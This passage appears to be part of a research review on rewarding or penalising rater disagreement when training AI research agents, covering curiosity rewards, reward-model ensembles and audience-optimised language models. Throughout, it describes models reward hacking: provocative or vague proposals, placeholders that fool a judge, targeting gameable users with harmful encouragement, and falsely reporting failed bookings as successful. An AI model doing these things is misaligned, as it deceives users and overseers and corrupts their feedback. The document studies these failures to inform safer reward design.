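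The analogy is loose, since those participants judged compromises on political questions and raters of research look for promise. The simulated ambiguity scores also matched human ones only moderately in the one domain where Dong and colleagues checked, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Still, their result is a good reason to doubt that vagueness alone would get the highest ratings. The agent might also need an exciting phrase, such as "true intentions", that at least some raters will read generously.

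### Provocation

The provocative version is clear enough, and its raters disagree about its claim. Those who already distrust behavioural testing enjoy the attack, while those who have built their careers on such tests resent it. Under any reward for disagreement, the enthusiasts' high ratings can raise the agent's reward, and under a heavily weighted variance bonus, the resentful raters' low ratings raise it too.

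None of the studies cited here measured how provocative scientific papers were. The nearest evidence is on whether attention goes to reliable work. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, counted citations of 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. Other researchers had repeated an experiment from each paper. Papers whose results did not hold up had on average 153 more citations than those whose results did. Among the citations they checked that were made after a failed replication, only 12 percent acknowledged the failure.

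Experts betting on the replications had predicted fairly well which ones would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is more interesting, though they could not test this, partly because they had no data on rejected papers. If a paper can be accepted for being either reliable enough or interesting enough, some of the most interesting accepted papers will be unreliable, even if the two qualities are unrelated among submissions. A variance bonus creates the same kind of trade-off, because a proposal can make up for a lower mean rating with a wider spread of ratings.

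Other evidence is mixed. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that the citation gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models received about 3.4 more citations in its 2013 to 2020 data.

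In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared the citations of 228 psychology papers before and after a failed replication. Citations fell by an average of 14 percent relative to the expected trend, and the decline grew over time. This challenges the finding that a failed replication makes no difference to later citations. It suggests that scientists do correct themselves, but slowly, over years of published criticism. A policy receives its reward as soon as the panel has scored the proposal, so correction this slow would come too late to change the reward.

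Citations also differ from scores, and a result can be interesting without offending anyone. The citation studies make it plausible that unreliable work can attract attention, but they don't show whether attacking a cherished assumption would split a panel of experts, or whether most experts would mark down an obvious overstatement whichever side they were on.

### One school or one rater

An agent can also keep its claims clear and polite but try to please only part of the panel. *A Theory of Likes* (Benkert and Schmutzler, 2026) gives a simple model of how this works, though it is about restaurants and other consumer products. A product can be good or bad in two respects, such as food and service. Everyone wants both to be good, but people weigh them differently. The paper calls a product controversial if it is good in one respect and bad in the other.

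In their model, a person of type i gives a weight of 1/2 + i to one quality and 1/2 − i to the other. Suppose half a panel has i = 0.4 and cares mainly about theory, and the other half has i = −0.4 and cares mainly about practical use. A proposal with excellent theory and no practical use is worth 0.9 to the first half and 0.1 to the second. If the model also allowed middling quality, a proposal that was halfway good in both respects would be worth 0.5 to everyone. An agent that puts everything into theory instead raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.4, but the mean stays at 0.5 and the total quality is the same.

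The rewording in the example takes even less effort, because the experiment doesn't change. The agent uses one school's vocabulary, presents the test as settling that school's favourite question, and hides whatever others would value. A version aimed at one person, like the ideas from Gu and colleagues' policies, might praise that rater's best-known method or otherwise suit their taste. Unlike the champion maximum, a variance bonus gives a high reward only if the favoured school is large or its opponents dislike the proposal intensely.

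### Obscurity and length

A rater who cannot follow a proposal has to guess at its merit, and might guess differently next week. If a proposal is very long, its score may depend on which pages the rater read closely. Confusing proposals and very long ones both add rater noise. Ambiguity creates a different kind of disagreement, in which raters settle firmly on different readings.

Obscure writing mainly exploits the champion maximum. If the noise in ratings follows a bell curve and an obscure rewrite doubles its standard deviation from 0.5 to 1, the expected maximum from ten raters rises by 0.77 points, while a variance bonus with a weight of 0.2 rises by only about 0.14.

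Studies of human writing suggest that hard-to-read text sometimes impresses people, although they measured its average appeal and not the noise in individual scores. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reviews several of these studies. In one, of 264,156 abstracts from five American universities, abstracts that were harder to read tended to attract more citations. In another, of marketing articles, the correlation between readability and citations was only −0.02.

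The evidence on length is no clearer. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites a study in which the abstracts of highly cited articles in *The Lancet* had 2.5 to 7 times as many words as those of poorly cited ones. Important papers may have longer abstracts because there is more to report. The paper also cites experimental evidence that longer abstracts don't necessarily hold more of a reader's attention.

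Frankenhuis and colleagues describe a study of Britain's national research assessment in which researchers trained machine-learning models on scientists' mock ratings. The models rated harder-to-read abstracts more highly. A reward model with the same tendency would reward obscurity even if the reward were the average rating, with no bonus for noise.

### How training would find these routes

The policy can learn to divide its raters without knowing that they disagree or intending to mislead them, because training reinforces whichever proposals in a group score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one of each version in the table. Under averaging, the plain version is 0.45 above the group's average and gets the strongest reinforcement. Under the variance bonus, it is 0.43 below, and the provocative version is 1.05 above. Under the champion maximum, the provocative and one-school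 versions are each 0.75 above, and the plain version is 1.25 below.

Training on many topics will strengthen whatever the rewarded proposals had in common, such as opening with an attack on a rival method. Frankenhuis and colleagues describe a similar process among human scientists. Even if everyone acts in good faith, ambiguous theories can spread because journals and funders reward the apparent success of the scientists who use them.

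This can happen only if the policy sometimes produces such variants to begin with. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of vague abstracts and polemics, so that seems likely. They don't have to be common. In an idealised form of this training, after n updates

odds of provocative against plain = starting odds × exp(nηΔ),

where η is the size of each training step and Δ is the difference between the two expected rewards. In the table, Δ is 1.49 under the variance bonus. With η at 0.1, a provocative style that starts at one proposal in 50 becomes as common as the plain style after about 26 updates. If it starts at one in 1,000, that takes about 46 updates.

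Real training is less smooth. When only one proposal in 1,000 is provocative, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight will contain one, so the policy may make no progress for a long time. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy can also stop the growth in provocative proposals early.

The effect must also repeat across panels. A proposal that splits one panel by chance earns a high reward once, but Δ is an average, so splits that the writing didn't cause cancel out over many updates. Appeals to one school of thought work only when its members are often on the panel. Flattering one rater works reliably only if that rater, or a reward model trained on their scores, keeps scoring the agent's proposals.

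Finally, the policy must produce divisive proposals more often than insightful ones. An insightful proposal that all ten raters give an 8 would earn 8 under the variance bonus, compared with 7.57 for the provocative version. But suppose the policy writes one provocative proposal in 50 and one insightful proposal in 10,000. Under the idealised formula, insight takes about 120 updates to become as common as provocation, and at the start only one in 1,250 groups of eight proposals would contain an insight. Under the champion maximum, insight never catches up, because the provocative version earns 9. A more capable policy would produce insights more often, which weakens the prediction, although it might also write more effective provocations.

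### When good research provokes

A critic could reply that much of the best research also divides experts, and that new ideas often start out vague. A developer who trained an agent to avoid disagreement and vagueness might get the cautious work that rewards for disagreement were meant to replace.

This reply has good support. Lamers et al., in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, call disagreement essential to scientific progress. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) measured how well language models could predict the text of scientific papers. Less predictable papers received citations from a wider range of disciplines but fewer citations in the short term, which fits the complaint that conventional measures undervalue surprising work. Frankenhuis and colleagues accept that ambiguity may be unavoidable early in a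 field, and even useful, because different readings can lead researchers to try different things.

An early idea differs from the vague version in the example if its author is open about what remains undecided. The author might write that they don't yet know whether deception should include evasive answers, and that they will try both definitions in a pilot study. The raters would then be scoring the same uncertain plan. The vagueness in the example isn't justified in this way, because the experiment is already settled and the wording hides it.

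A provocative claim belongs in a proposal if the work could show it to be wrong. The example experiment compares a probe with a text classifier in a single game, so no result from it could establish that behavioural testing is worthless. An agent with a serious case against behavioural testing would run the strongest behavioural tests on the same model and state in advance which results would count against its view. Some of the panel might still hate that proposal, but they could explain what they expected the experiment to find.

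For specialist appeal and difficult writing, the question is again whether the enthusiasts could explain the proposal's merit in ordinary terms, and would still value it if they did. Some cases will stay hard to judge. Sterner notes that "biodiversity" has helped biologists and policymakers work together partly because they can understand it differently, and that using it this way need not be in bad faith. The word "function" was more contentious in ENCODE, a project that studied molecular activity across the human genome. Part of the dispute over its results was whether the project had used the word in a confusing way that exaggerated what it had found.

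## What happened when learning systems were rewarded or penalised for disagreement?

Researchers have rewarded and penalised disagreement among trained models, but not among human experts. Agents exploring mazes and games often did better when they were rewarded for finding disagreement, because the models that disagreed kept learning and came to agree. Language models often did better with a penalty, because the reward models that scored them stayed fixed and disagreed most where some of those reward models were wrong. A panel of experts resembles the fixed reward models in that its disagreement may never fade, but the comparison is uncertain because experts' disagreement may also reflect real merit in the work they are rating.

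### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Some tasks give an agent very little reward to learn from. An agent in a maze may get one point for reaching the exit and nothing before that, so it can't tell which early moves were good. Designers can add a curiosity reward for reaching situations that are hard to predict. A separate model, the predictor, estimates what the agent will observe after each action, and the reward is the size of the predictor's error. The predictor trains on everything the agent observes, so familiar places soon yield little reward and the agent moves on.

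Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). An agent rewarded only for reaching the exit never found it. With the curiosity reward added, the agent usually learned to reach the exit every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Random pictures can't be predicted, so changing channels kept earning the curiosity reward. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the exit reliably after long training.

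An agent rewarded for its predictor's error can get stuck watching a TV that shows random pictures, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this as reward hacking, because the error was supposed to measure how much the agent could learn from an observation, and the agent can learn nothing from random pictures.

Burda and colleagues also used the same curiosity reward to train agents on 48 Atari games, with no reward for points. The agents outscored random play in 70 to 75 percent of the games, depending on how the predictor represented the screen. The noisy-TV effect did not appear in those games, so the researchers built the maze to demonstrate it. A reward can therefore look sound until the agent has access to something that exploits it. Burda and colleagues warned especially about cases where the agent controls the randomness, as it did with the channel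 switch. A research agent has similar control over its raters' disagreement, because it chooses the wording they react to.

The problem arises from confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove, with aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world that contains both. In one half, a predictor can learn what each cell shows. In the other, every visit to a cell produces 200 new random pixels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best guess for each pixel is 0.5, which leaves a total error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the predictor trains.

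### Rewarding disagreement among predictors

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, rewarded the agent for disagreement among several predictors instead of for one predictor's error. They trained five predictors, each with different starting values and a different random sample of the agent's experience, and used the variance of the five predictions as the reward. The predictions differ in places the agent has rarely visited, because the predictors have little data there. They also differ at first for a TV screen showing random images, but with enough data every predictor outputs the average image, and the reward fades even though the predictions are still wrong.

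Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples there is nothing left to learn from either transition, so a good curiosity reward should treat them alike. Prediction error kept giving a higher reward for the random transition, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In 3D navigation, the two rewards worked about equally well without a TV, but disagreement worked better when there was a TV.

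Another solution is to reward only improvement. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this was the first fix proposed, in 1991. Hou, An and Du (2025) developed a recent version, called learning progress monitoring, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. A second network estimates the error expected from the previous version of the predictor, and the reward is that estimate minus the current version's error. Once the predictor stops improving, the reward disappears, even if the error remains large.

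Suppose the brightness of a random screen has a variance of 1, and each predictor guesses the average of the frames it has seen. The table uses squared errors and shows how the three expected rewards differ.

| Reward | After 10 frames | After 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Variance among predictors | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Improvement from the latest frame | 0.011 | 0.0001 |

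Disagreement among predictors fades more slowly than learning progress, so noise can distract an agent rewarded for disagreement for longer. Hou and colleagues tested the effect of noise with a simulated car on a hilly track, adding an action that replaced the car's true observations with random numbers. Adding this action reduced the average share of possible states explored from 91 to 61 percent for agents rewarded for disagreement, and from 77 to 67 percent for agents rewarded for learning progress. The difference between the two rewards with noise is uncertain because each average came from five runs that varied widely.

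### A bonus that helped robots

These experiments rewarded disagreement about what would happen next. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) rewarded disagreement about how good an action was, which is closer to a panel's disagreement. A simulated robot arm learned tasks such as opening a drawer. A program compared pairs of short clips of the arm's behaviour and always chose the one with the higher true reward. Three reward models learned from these choices, and the arm received a bonus based on the standard deviation of their scores.

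The bonus for disagreement raised the success rate from 80 to 100 percent in a task of sweeping an object into a hole, with 10,000 comparisons from the teacher. In a door-unlocking task with 5,000 comparisons, it raised the rate from 66 to 80 percent, but the size of that gain is unclear because success varied by about 40 percentage points across five runs. Still, the experiment shows that a bonus for disagreement does not always lead to worse behaviour.

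Two features of the method limited the opportunity for reward hacking. The weight on the bonus shrank exponentially during training, so the robot increasingly optimised the mean score. The reward models also retrained on new comparisons as the robot explored. If one model gave a useless movement a high score, the teacher could compare that movement with a better one, and retraining on the comparison could correct the score.

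Later methods have kept this combination of a bonus and new feedback. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) increases the reward where its reward models disagree. These models can become so similar that the bonus stops encouraging exploration, so the method resets them. *UBP2* (2026) separates reducible from irreducible uncertainty in its reward models and uses the reducible part to guide exploration.

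### Why a panel's disagreement may last

In all these cases the disagreeing models learned from the same evidence, either what happened next or what a single teacher preferred. Experts usually score a proposal before anyone has done the research, so they have no result to learn from. They also differ in training and in what they think matters. If an agent later submits another provocative proposal, the panel may split in the same way and the agent may earn the same bonus.

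With a weight of 0.2 on the variance, disagreement added 1.97 points to the reward of the provocative proposal in the earlier example. If the raters' opinions don't change, a similar proposal will earn the same bonus on the thousandth training step as on the first. In the idealised TV example, by contrast, disagreement among the predictors had fallen to 1 percent of the screen's variance after 100 frames.

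Replacing the experts with reward models would not solve this. A fixed reward model's scores stay the same until the developer retrains it, and retraining might preserve the disagreement if the developer trains a separate model for each expert. Liang and colleagues' reward models came to agree because they were all learning one teacher's preferences. Models of experts who really disagree should reproduce that disagreement more accurately as they are trained.

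Some disagreement would fade. Experts might recognise a repeated trick, tire of a provocative style or change their minds after reading new results. Rewarding disagreement that experts later resolve would be closer to rewarding learning progress than an ordinary variance bonus is. But a dispute over which problems matter could continue indefinitely, even if every rater were careful and well informed. Unlike random pixels, such a dispute may be important even if it is never resolved, but while it lasts the agent can keep earning the bonus without doing anything new.

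### Penalising disagreement among reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested a penalty for disagreement among reward models, applied to a policy that wrote answers to instructions. They used a model with 7 billion parameters as the true standard in place of human judgement. It compared pairs of answers, and five much smaller reward models learned from its choices. The smaller models had the same data and design but different random seeds. In one version, the researchers reversed 25 percent of the choices to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

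They tested three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a weight times the variance. The last penalises disagreement, whereas a variance bonus rewards it. This might help when some models overrate an answer. Suppose a mediocre answer deserves a 5 but two of the five models mistakenly give it a 9. Its mean is 6.6 and its variance is 3.84, so the mean ranks it above a sound answer that receives five 6s. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the mediocre answer's reward falls to 4.68, while the sound answer's stays at 6 because its scores don't vary.

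The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward, with no further training. Coste and colleagues tried up to 12,500 answers per instruction, using reward models with 44 million parameters. The ensembles improved final quality over the average result from a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with accurate labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, in which the true quality of the chosen answers falls as their measured reward rises. Taking the minimum reward or penalising variance prevented this.

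The researchers then trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy through many small updates. The variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. The usual remedy is a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. Combining the variance penalty with a KL penalty weighted at 0.01 prevented overoptimisation without a noticeable loss of quality. In the noisy-label experiments, a single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which limited the policy's improvement.

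The same experiment offers the most direct evidence of how optimisation affects disagreement. When the labels were noisy, training the policy on the mean score of five reward models increased the variance among them about 2.5-fold. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from the mean limited the increase to about 20 percent. The policy trained on the mean had therefore moved towards answers the reward models disagreed about, even though it was not rewarded for disagreement, because a few overestimates were enough to raise the mean. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a policy finds responses that some, but not all, models in an ensemble overrate.

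*Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, used human preference data and found weaker support for a penalty. Disagreement among reward models again rose during training, and ensembles again did better than single models. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n summaries chosen by the mean score of five reward models beat the original policy's summaries 90 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a single model. But subtracting the standard deviation usually made little difference, and the plain mean performed best or nearly best. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summary task. The large benefit of a variance penalty in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiment may therefore not carry over to other data and models.

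### Errors that every model shares

A penalty for disagreement cannot detect a mistake that all the reward models make. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly half, although lists made up only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these habits high scores, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

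The ensembles worked better when their members were more varied. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that had separate initial training on general text with models that shared this stage and differed only in their final training. On the summary task, the separately trained group won 90 percent of comparisons and the other group 87.3 percent. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built their reward models by adding small trainable components to one shared language model. They found these models too similar to give useful estimates of uncertainty, so they added a training term that made the components differ more. They then subtracted the standard deviation of the models' scores from the reward, which reduced overoptimisation in both summarising and answering questions.

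More reward models do not solve the problem if they keep making the same mistakes. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that averaging removes independent errors, with the remaining gap in performance shrinking in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is best under the biased reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that correlated judges add votes without adding as much information. If the errors of k judges have equal variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as accurate as that of

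k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

This complicates the argument against rewarding disagreement. Raters may agree only because a policy has found an error they share, so penalising disagreement can favour a dull or formulaic answer that nobody objects to. A disagreement bonus would add nothing to the reward for an error that all the raters make equally, but it would add to the reward for errors that fool only some of them, which the variance penalty helped to control.

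### How far the evidence reaches

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a predictor to reproduce the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The predictor's error was larger for unfamiliar answers. A curiosity reward would add this error, but they subtracted it because the reward model was less reliable on answers unlike those it had learned from.

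On school mathematics problems, the reward model alone picked a correct answer from 512 candidates 71.5 percent of the time, down from 79.3 percent with fewer candidates. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1 percent. On harder reasoning tasks unlike the predictor's training data, accuracy ended at 1.7 percent with the reward model alone and 11 percent with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1 percent.

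That last result helps explain why the penalty worked. On questions with a known answer, familiar solutions can be safer than whatever a weak reward model scores highest. But a research agent that always chose the most familiar proposal would produce the cautious work that critics of average scores want to avoid. The experiment also measured how unfamiliar an answer was to one reward model, not how much several models disagreed.

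None of these language-model experiments rewarded disagreement. In Hahami and colleagues' formula, an optimistic bonus and a pessimistic penalty differ only in sign, but they need not have equal and opposite effects on training. A small bonus might change little, while a large one might lead the policy to produce outputs that were never sampled in the penalty experiments. A bonus could plausibly do harm, because training on the mean already increased disagreement and a bonus would increase it further. Liang and colleagues' robot experiments are evidence against this, although they had a consistent teacher that could correct the reward models. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout training and left open whether their results would hold if the reward models kept learning from new feedback.

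Disagreement among reward models also differs in meaning from disagreement among experts. Coste and colleagues treated one model's judgements as correct and reversed some labels at random, so any reward model that departed from those judgements was wrong by definition. The answer that two of five reward models overrated has the same mean and variance as panel D, the contested proposal that received four 9s and six 5s. With the reward models, it made sense to distrust the high scores. But four experts who give a proposal a 9 may have noticed something that the other six missed, and in that case a penalty for disagreement would train the agent to stop making such proposals.

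## Do language models turn provocative, vague or partisan when an audience scores them?

Language models sometimes turn provocative, vague or partisan even when the reward is ordinary approval. Small models that learned to win votes from a simulated audience became slightly more populist, and models that learned from users' ratings began to single out the users who were easiest to please. A generator of research ideas became vaguer as it was optimised for a judge's reward. But none of these experiments rewarded disagreement, and in most of them language models played the audience. They make controversy-seeking more plausible, but they can't show how much a variance bonus or a champion maximum would add.

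### Campaign messages that win votes

Election campaigns offer a fairly direct test of whether training a model for approval makes it provocative. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write campaign messages. The model read a candidate's biography and wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty voters, each with a different personal description, who commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message most voters chose and, in a second version, also to predict the voters' comments. They repeated the procedure with sales pitches and with social media posts about news stories.

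GPT-4o then checked the messages for disinformation and for populist rhetoric, which sets ordinary people against a corrupt or dangerous enemy. All figures in the table are percentages. In the contest rows, 50 would mean that training made no difference.

| Measure | Model | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election contests won against the untrained model | Qwen | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
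| | Llama | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Campaign messages with populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Campaign messages with disinformation | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Social media contests won against the untrained model | Qwen | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| | Llama | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media posts with disinformation | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
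| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution". After training, its message included an attack on "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The candidate's record is the same in both, but the new wording adds an enemy, much as the provocative version of the probe experiment added an attack on behavioural testing. About a quarter of the messages were populist before any training, so training only had to make an existing style a little more common.

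The changes look larger in the paper's summary, which lists a 4.9 percent gain in votes alongside 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric and 22.3 percent more disinformation. The vote gain is from Llama, while both increases are from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in votes in that version. The increases are also relative, so the 12.5 percent means that populist rhetoric rose from 26.7 to 30.0 percent of Qwen's messages.

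Chance could explain part of the small rises in populism. If each figure comes from one message for each of the 1,024 test candidates, the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. On that assumption, Qwen's rise of 3.3 points is suggestive, and Llama's rise of 2 points is no larger than its standard error. Both models moved in the same direction, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, is about four times its standard error and much harder to attribute to chance.

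Llama's posts moved the other way, with disinformation falling from 7.8 to 5.5 percent while the posts became slightly more popular with the simulated users. So audience approval does not always favour falsehood, even within one experiment. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen and the two models ended up close together, so the audience may have been pulling both towards a similar style.

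Vagueness also appeared, but only in an example. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training on votes, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", which is hard to check. The pitch from a version also trained on comments described the case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description.

The reward in these experiments was a majority vote, which ignores both the margin of victory and how strongly voters feel. If eleven voters slightly prefer an aggressive message and nine detest it, the message wins, and the model learns from it exactly as if all twenty had chosen it. If the voters had given scores instead, nine very low ones would have lowered the average. A divisive message can therefore win a majority vote, but it earns no extra reward for being divisive, whereas a variance bonus would give it one.

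The reward gave the models no reason to seek opponents, which makes the small rise in populism more interesting. But the published win rates don't show whether the populist messages split the simulated voters. Those voters were also laypeople choosing between two short texts. The models made only one pass through the training data, so the experiment can't show whether the drift would continue. El and Zou tested one set of results on people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. They did not run a similar test for the campaign messages.

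### Singling out the easiest rater

A champion maximum rewards a policy for exciting even one rater, so it matters whether the policy can find the rater who is easiest to excite. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can do this when it has information about its rater. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while the others gave good ratings for sound advice.

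Each conversation began with a description of the user that hinted at their character. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It singled them out even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. In a separate setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the chatbot learned to give partisan answers that strongly agreed with those opinions, however extreme.

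The model had been through safety training and rarely behaved this way at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. When they used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the results varied by setting. A booking assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped doing this but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

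Later work suggests that such behaviour is common, but that models can please an audience without it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only on how far they shift a listener's beliefs become substantially more misaligned, because the reward doesn't distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. Some of the models' false statements came from deception and others from their ordinary tendency to make things up. The researchers then combined explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took account of how the model persuaded. The resulting models were better behaved and more persuasive, even at smaller sizes.

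Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot receives a user's messages before it answers, but a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will later score its output. The model can't adapt to that rater's weaknesses, so it can learn only the tricks that work on average across all raters. A research agent whose proposals go to anonymous, changing panels would be in the same position.

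Under a champion maximum, though, the agent needs only a good chance that someone on the panel is susceptible, and it doesn't need to know who. Suppose 2 percent of experts fall for a certain flourish. A proposal with the flourish gets a 9 from any such expert, but its highest score is 6 if the panel has none. Without the flourish, its highest score is always 7.

A random panel of ten includes at least one susceptible expert 18 percent of the time. The flourish then earns an average of 6 + 3 × 0.18, or about 6.5, compared with 7 for the plain proposal. It would earn more than the plain proposal only with 21 or more raters. But if the same ten people or ten fixed reward models score every proposal, and one of them is susceptible, the flourish earns 9 every time. If the reward were the average score, moving that one rater from 6 to 9 would add only 0.3.

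Rotating the panel would therefore weaken this kind of targeting when susceptible raters are rare, but not when a whole school of thought is susceptible. If one expert in five is susceptible to the flourish, a random panel of ten will include at least one such expert 89 percent of the time, and the flourish earns about 8.7.

### Writing for one researcher's taste

Researchers already train research agents on the tastes of particular, known raters. Gu and colleagues, for example, trained a separate policy for each of their five raters. Their three language-model judges were GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the share of 30 comparisons in which each judge preferred an idea from another judge's policy to one from its own.

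| Judge | Terra's policy | Gemini's policy | Haiku's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | – | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 3.3% | – | 36.7% |
| Haiku | 33.3% | 36.7% | – |

A share of 36.7 percent is 11 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be luck on its own. But all six results point the same way, and together the judges preferred their own policy in 128 of 180 comparisons. The judges read the ideas after another model had restated them in plain wording, so some of the difference must have survived rewriting. This suggests that the policies had learned what each judge liked in an idea as well as how to phrase it.

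If Terra and Gemini judged the same 30 pairs of ideas, as the design implies, they disagreed on at least 18 of them. Terra preferred the idea from its own policy in 19 pairs, while Gemini preferred that policy's idea in only 1. Before any policy training, a reward model built from Terra's ratings had matched Gemini's preference in 84 percent of pairs.

Two judges with fairly similar tastes disagreed about most of the pairs once a separate policy had learned to write for each of them. Part of the contrast arises because the earlier ideas came from five language models of very different ability, and judges agree more easily when one idea is plainly worse. Still, nobody rewarded these policies for dividing the judges. A champion maximum across the three judges would have given each policy a high reward for pleasing its own judge, whatever the others thought.

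Human raters on a mixed panel might agree with each other more than with the language models. The reward model trained on one PhD student's ratings predicted the other student's preferences correctly about 75 percent of the time. The one trained on Haiku's ratings was correct 54 percent of the time for the first student and 46 percent for the second, about as good as guessing. An agent rewarded by a champion maximum on such a panel could therefore write for the language models and neglect the people.

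The evidence from people is more limited. The two students each judged 30 pairs of ideas, comparing their own policy with GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, but did not take part in the comparisons between policies. They preferred their own policy's ideas in 19 and 17 pairs. If they had chosen at random, they would have done so in at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8 percent of the time. The comparisons with GPT-4.1 also test whether the ideas were appealing in general, not whether a policy had captured one student's taste at the expense of everyone else's.

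Learning a rater's taste is not necessarily reward hacking. A scientist who wants help with their own work may reasonably prefer ideas suited to their interests, and providing such ideas was the system's purpose. This becomes a problem when a developer treats one rater's enthusiasm as a sign that an idea is good for the field. The developer then believes the agent has found something the other raters missed, when it has learned what one rater likes.

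### Vague ideas and other shortcuts

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty ways of instructing the judge that rewarded their idea generator, and read the generator's outputs as training went on. They found that gaps in the reward could lead to placeholders that fooled the judge, and to ideas that were too long, vague or full of specific but irrelevant detail.

Vague ideas could score well under this reward because the judge was looking for a match with a published abstract, and a generic idea is compatible with many abstracts. Overloading an idea with detail may also have worked, since one of the details might match. Either fault would have raised the reward from a single judge without dividing a panel, so this is evidence that training can make research ideas vague, but not that vague ideas split experts. Salimi and colleagues do not report how often each fault occurred. Some of the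 length may also have come from the training algorithm. Its standard form favours long outputs, so the researchers used a corrected version.

The placeholder trick shows how abruptly a policy can settle on a shortcut. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and was close to its maximum of 1 by the eleventh. A developer watching only the average reward would have thought the training had gone very well. The researchers found the trick by reading outputs that had received full reward.

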